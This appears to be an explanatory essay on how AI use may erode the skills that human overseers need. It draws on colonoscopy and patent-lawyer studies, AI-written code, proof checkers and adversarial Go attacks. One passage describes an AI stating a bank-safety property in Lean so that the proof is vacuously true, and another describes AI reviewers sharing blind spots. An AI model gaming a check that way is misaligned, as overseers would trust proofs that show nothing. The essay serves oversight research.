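Bainbridge gave two reasons to expect overseers to lose their skill. Physical skills such as timing fade with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process may handle it like a beginner. People also recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. They develop a working knowledge of a process only by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

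Bainbridge's prediction was well reasoned, but she had not measured operators before and after automation. The best-known before-and-after measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with those done on days without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4%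 of 648 patients after. If AI caused the whole drop, doctors missed every adenoma in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before.

The total number of colonoscopies also rose over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Osmani also questions whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and says they may only have changed their habits.

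The study's other figures are further reasons for caution. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was no better than before AI arrived, although AI has raised detection in many trials. The doctors may have become less attentive, cancelling out AI's benefit, or the workload or mix of patients may have lowered detection on all days. Most of the drop came from the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. A group that starts with an unusually high rate often falls back towards the average anyway.

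A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the percentage of patients in whom doctors found a growth. The Polish study counted adenomas and the Norwegian trial counted polyps of at least 5 mm, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

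| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become less vigilant rather than less skilled. This is only partly reassuring because, like the Polish doctors, overseers work with AI every day and have to notice when it fails.

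The Norwegian trial does not rule out a smaller loss. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm. Direct evidence is scarce in the rest of medicine too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

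Doctors might also be using their attention differently. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with AI may search less for growths and concentrate more on examining the whole bowel and deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a way of generating hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

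### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

The patent-lawyer experiment by David Autor and colleagues avoids some of these problems because the researchers assigned AI access at random. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 133 lawyers at 11 US firms began the experiment and 91 completed all of it. Independent attorneys scored the work without knowing who had AI. Drafts by lawyers with AI were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90.

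The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports on lawyers who reviewed and marked up a patent draft without AI, a task close to what an overseer does. Those who had spent the previous three months working with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others, so working with AI had evidently not made them worse reviewers on average. The gain was 0.45 standard deviations among senior lawyers. Junior lawyers, with less than seven years' experience, showed no average gain, although they had improved most while they had AI.

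Autor told Fortune that young professionals "need to beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*). The advice is sensible, but the experiment is only weak evidence for it. According to a post on a Korean programming forum, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), only 24 junior lawyers took the final test, and just 7 of them had worked without AI. With groups of 17 and 7, the margin of error is about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the junior lawyers may have gained as much as the senior ones or lost a good deal. Google also paid for the experiment and supplied the tool.

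Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), the trial's public registration, describes a plan to study lawyers at various levels of expertise, so the comparison by experience was at least planned in advance. If senior lawyers did gain more, it may be because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth learning from.

Skills gained with AI can also last. Yao cites a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which staff who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they first used it. This qualifies the second premise. People do need practice, but working with AI can provide some of it, particularly for those who can already judge its suggestions.

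### Is AI replacing the practice?

AI companies are among the places where programming has changed most. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it. Two years earlier, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI's share of Google's code was 25%.

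A high AI share of code does not prove that people write less code themselves. Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day by hand in 2024 and now contributes 4,500. If AI writes 95% of them, the engineer still writes 225 by hand. AI's share would have to exceed about 98% before the engineer wrote less than in 2024. It may well be that high, but researchers would need to count hand-written lines to find out.

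The same figures raise more doubt about reviewing. An engineer who spent a full eight-hour day reading those 4,500 lines would have about six seconds per line. Engineers probably read some parts closely, run tests and leave the rest to AI reviewers. They get a lot of practice at deciding what deserves attention, but less at tracing how an unfamiliar program works, a skill they may need when something goes wrong.

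Many of these engineers learned to program before AI could do it. Like the first operators of automated plants, they can draw on skills from earlier work. Someone who joins in 2026 may direct AI from the first week. They might still become a good reviewer, since reviewing is a form of practice. But nobody has yet compared people who learned to review after years of writing code with people who started by reviewing code written by AI.

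AI is also taking over some of the directing. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Moving to higher-level work therefore keeps people in practice only as long as AI doesn't take over that work too.

Beginners have the strongest reason to hand their work to AI. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* notes that AI raised productivity by 34% among novice and low-skilled customer-service workers but had minimal effects for the most experienced. Employers who give AI to the workers it helps most will be giving it to beginners, who most need practice. *The Capability Transfer* points out that when advice is usually right, accepting it makes sense every time, even though this removes the practice that builds expertise. Because each decision is reasonable on its own, neither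 the worker nor the employer gets a warning that skill is being lost.

Beginners who can't get jobs lose even the chance to practise with AI. US figures on announced job cuts and hiring don't show that beginners have fewer places to learn. Employers gave AI as the reason for 116,175 announced cuts in the first seven months of 2026, but total announced cuts were 41% lower than in 2025 and announced hiring was 37% higher.

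Hobby communities can provide some of the practice that people no longer get at work. A junior programmer whose employer expects AI to write all the code can still enter programming contests without AI or fix bugs by hand in the evening. This gives people outside the hobby a reason to care whether security contests and open-source projects continue to train newcomers.

### Proof checkers, AI reviewers and small groups of experts

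In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. If an AI system writes a thousand-page proof in Lean's language, nobody has to read it to know that the conclusion follows. The checker is much simpler than the AI and applies the same rules to every proof, so people can examine it once and then rely on it.

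Somebody still has to judge whether the statement an AI proved means what people think it means. Suppose a bank wants proof that no customer can withdraw more than their balance. The AI states this as "balance minus withdrawal is never below zero" and declares both amounts to be natural numbers (whole numbers from zero up). In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement is then true even if the program lets customers withdraw any amount. Lean will accept the proof, and only a person who knows both banking and Lean's definitions is likely to see that it doesn't show that withdrawals are limited to the balance.

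Proof checkers greatly reduce how much work people have to check, but checking the rest requires expertise. They also work only for claims that someone can state exactly. People can use them to show that a program never divides by zero, but not that a game is fun or that a patient should have an operation.

AI can also help people check AI where no formal proof is possible. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that an AI critic caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. At that time, people therefore contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms, which also requires them to understand the code.

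An AI reviewer helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the AI it reviews. Suppose a coding system produces 100 programs, each with a serious error. A second system that normally misses one error in ten would miss 10 of them. But if 40 of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, it would miss all 40 and 6 of the other 60, for a total of 46. Companies can reduce this problem by using AI reviewers that were trained differently, but they still need an independent way to find out which mistakes the systems share. Bainbridge raised the same problem with factory alarms, asking who would notice when the alarm itself failed.

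Perhaps a small group of experts would be enough to oversee AI. Few programmers today can read machine code, but software still works because some can. If a field needs 100 experts with 30-year careers, it has to replace only three or four a year. If each takes ten years to train, the field needs about 33 trainees at any time, or somewhat more if some drop out. A government or a large company could easily pay for that, even if everyone else in the field relied on AI.

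This is probably the best reply to the fourth premise, but it requires somebody to plan ahead. Each field needs its own group, since an expert in colonoscopy can't check a bank's software. The group also has to be large enough to deal with a serious failure in many places at once. If a field waits until most people have lost their skill, it will have few teachers left, and in Lambiotte's model it will also have trouble returning to unaided work.

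Experts working in a group also need coordination skills. A reviewer who finds a serious fault may have to persuade colleagues to delay a release, and reviewers have to divide the work so that each part gets proper attention. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, pairs without AI were better than people with AI at choosing the best of their own ideas, perhaps because a human partner raises objections. Overseers who practise alone with AI might become less used to raising and answering objections, but no study has tested this.

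### Learning from a system that plays better

Researchers can use board games to test whether people can learn from a system that plays better than they do. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in the chess program AlphaZero that grandmasters might not know. They searched the program's internal calculations for patterns that separated its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They kept the patterns that a second program could learn from examples and that were not typical of human games, and picked positions to illustrate each one. After studying these positions, the four grandmasters found AlphaZero's preferred moves more often.

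If AI can teach experts directly, practice on ordinary work may matter less. But the four grandmasters had spent most of their lives playing chess, so the study does not show that AI could teach a beginner to oversee it. The test also measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who learned one of its rare mistakes would have scored higher, whereas an overseer needs to recognise such mistakes.

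The method would work fairly well in programming or mathematics, where researchers can test whether a new idea leads to better solutions. It would be much harder to apply to legal advice or fiction. Researchers could still find patterns in an AI's work that people don't use, but without game results, they would have to ask experts whether a pattern is a deep insight or a bad habit, and the method was supposed to improve those experts' judgement.

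In Go, people have found a fault in a system that normally beats them. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to defeat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games, though it did not play Go well in general. The program got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones.

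Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick by studying the program's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent without a computer's help during play. An overseer may therefore be able to catch a far stronger system's mistakes without matching its overall ability. But professionals had been studying with superhuman engines for about five years when the researchers published the attack, so even experts who use a system every day may not discover its weaknesses.

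The attacking program could play a huge number of games and learn from the results. Security testers can search in a similar way for inputs that make a program crash or reveal a password. In work where success and failure are less clear, a program would first need a way to detect failure. It could find questions on which a medical AI contradicts itself, for example, but a doctor would have to decide which answer was wrong. Both answers might be wrong in a way that only a very good doctor would notice.

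### Keeping overseers in practice

Bainbridge's first suggestion for preserving skill was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Some operators apparently wanted this anyway, since at one plant Bainbridge knew of, they switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present. Where manual control is too risky or expensive, Bainbridge recommended simulators. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast reactions, and no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. The best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely get to practise on real problems.

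Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend scheduled practice without AI for doctors. The Polish results suggest that this may not be enough. After AI arrived, the doctors still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without it, probably far more than any hospital would schedule for practice, and their detection rate in those procedures still fell. If AI caused that fall, switching it off from time to time does not keep people vigilant. Doctors may also need feedback on what they miss during unaided work, as chess players do when they lose.

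Supervised tests without AI can provide some of that feedback. They can at least identify people who have the skill, as contests do in Yao's study, even if they don't lead anyone else to practise. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, since good results with AI can hide a decline. An employer could do this with a review task like the one in Autor and colleagues' experiment, which everyone completes unaided and independent experts score.

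Tests for overseers should measure whether they can find faults in other people's or AI's work, not only whether they can do good work themselves. One patent law firm describes such an exercise in *How AI Changes the Apprenticeship Path*. Trainees receive AI-written documents with deliberate flaws, along with the source material, and must find the flaws before anyone relies on the documents. The firm gives no results, so it is unclear how much trainees learn. Employers should probably keep such exercises separate from real work. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a working system if designers deliberately made it fail more often.

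Assistants that only give hints may do less harm to people's skills, but the evidence is limited. In the Turkish schools, hints prevented the harm that ready answers caused, but students who got hints did no better at mathematics than those without AI. People who get hints also practise only the part of the task that the hint leaves to them. When AI draws a box around a suspected growth, for example, the doctor still has to decide what the growth is, but the AI does the searching, which the Polish doctors seemed to do less well without it.

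Overseers could record their own judgement before they see AI's. In a study by Abdel-Karim and colleagues that Yao cites, doctors reflected more critically when a system's assessment differed from their own, and more superficially when it matched. Writing down an answer first would help overseers notice such differences, because if they see AI's answer first they may never form a view of their own. But this extra step takes time, and employers under pressure may drop it. Ma and colleagues found that ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to reduce how much of the task they completed.

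An open-source project could test this with few resources by randomly assigning volunteer reviewers to see an AI review either immediately or only after they submit their own. Six months later, they would all review the same changes without AI. These changes should include planted bugs that the AI reviewer usually misses, because the project most needs people to catch those. The project could then have some reviewers work in pairs to see whether they still question each other's conclusions and agree on what to fix.
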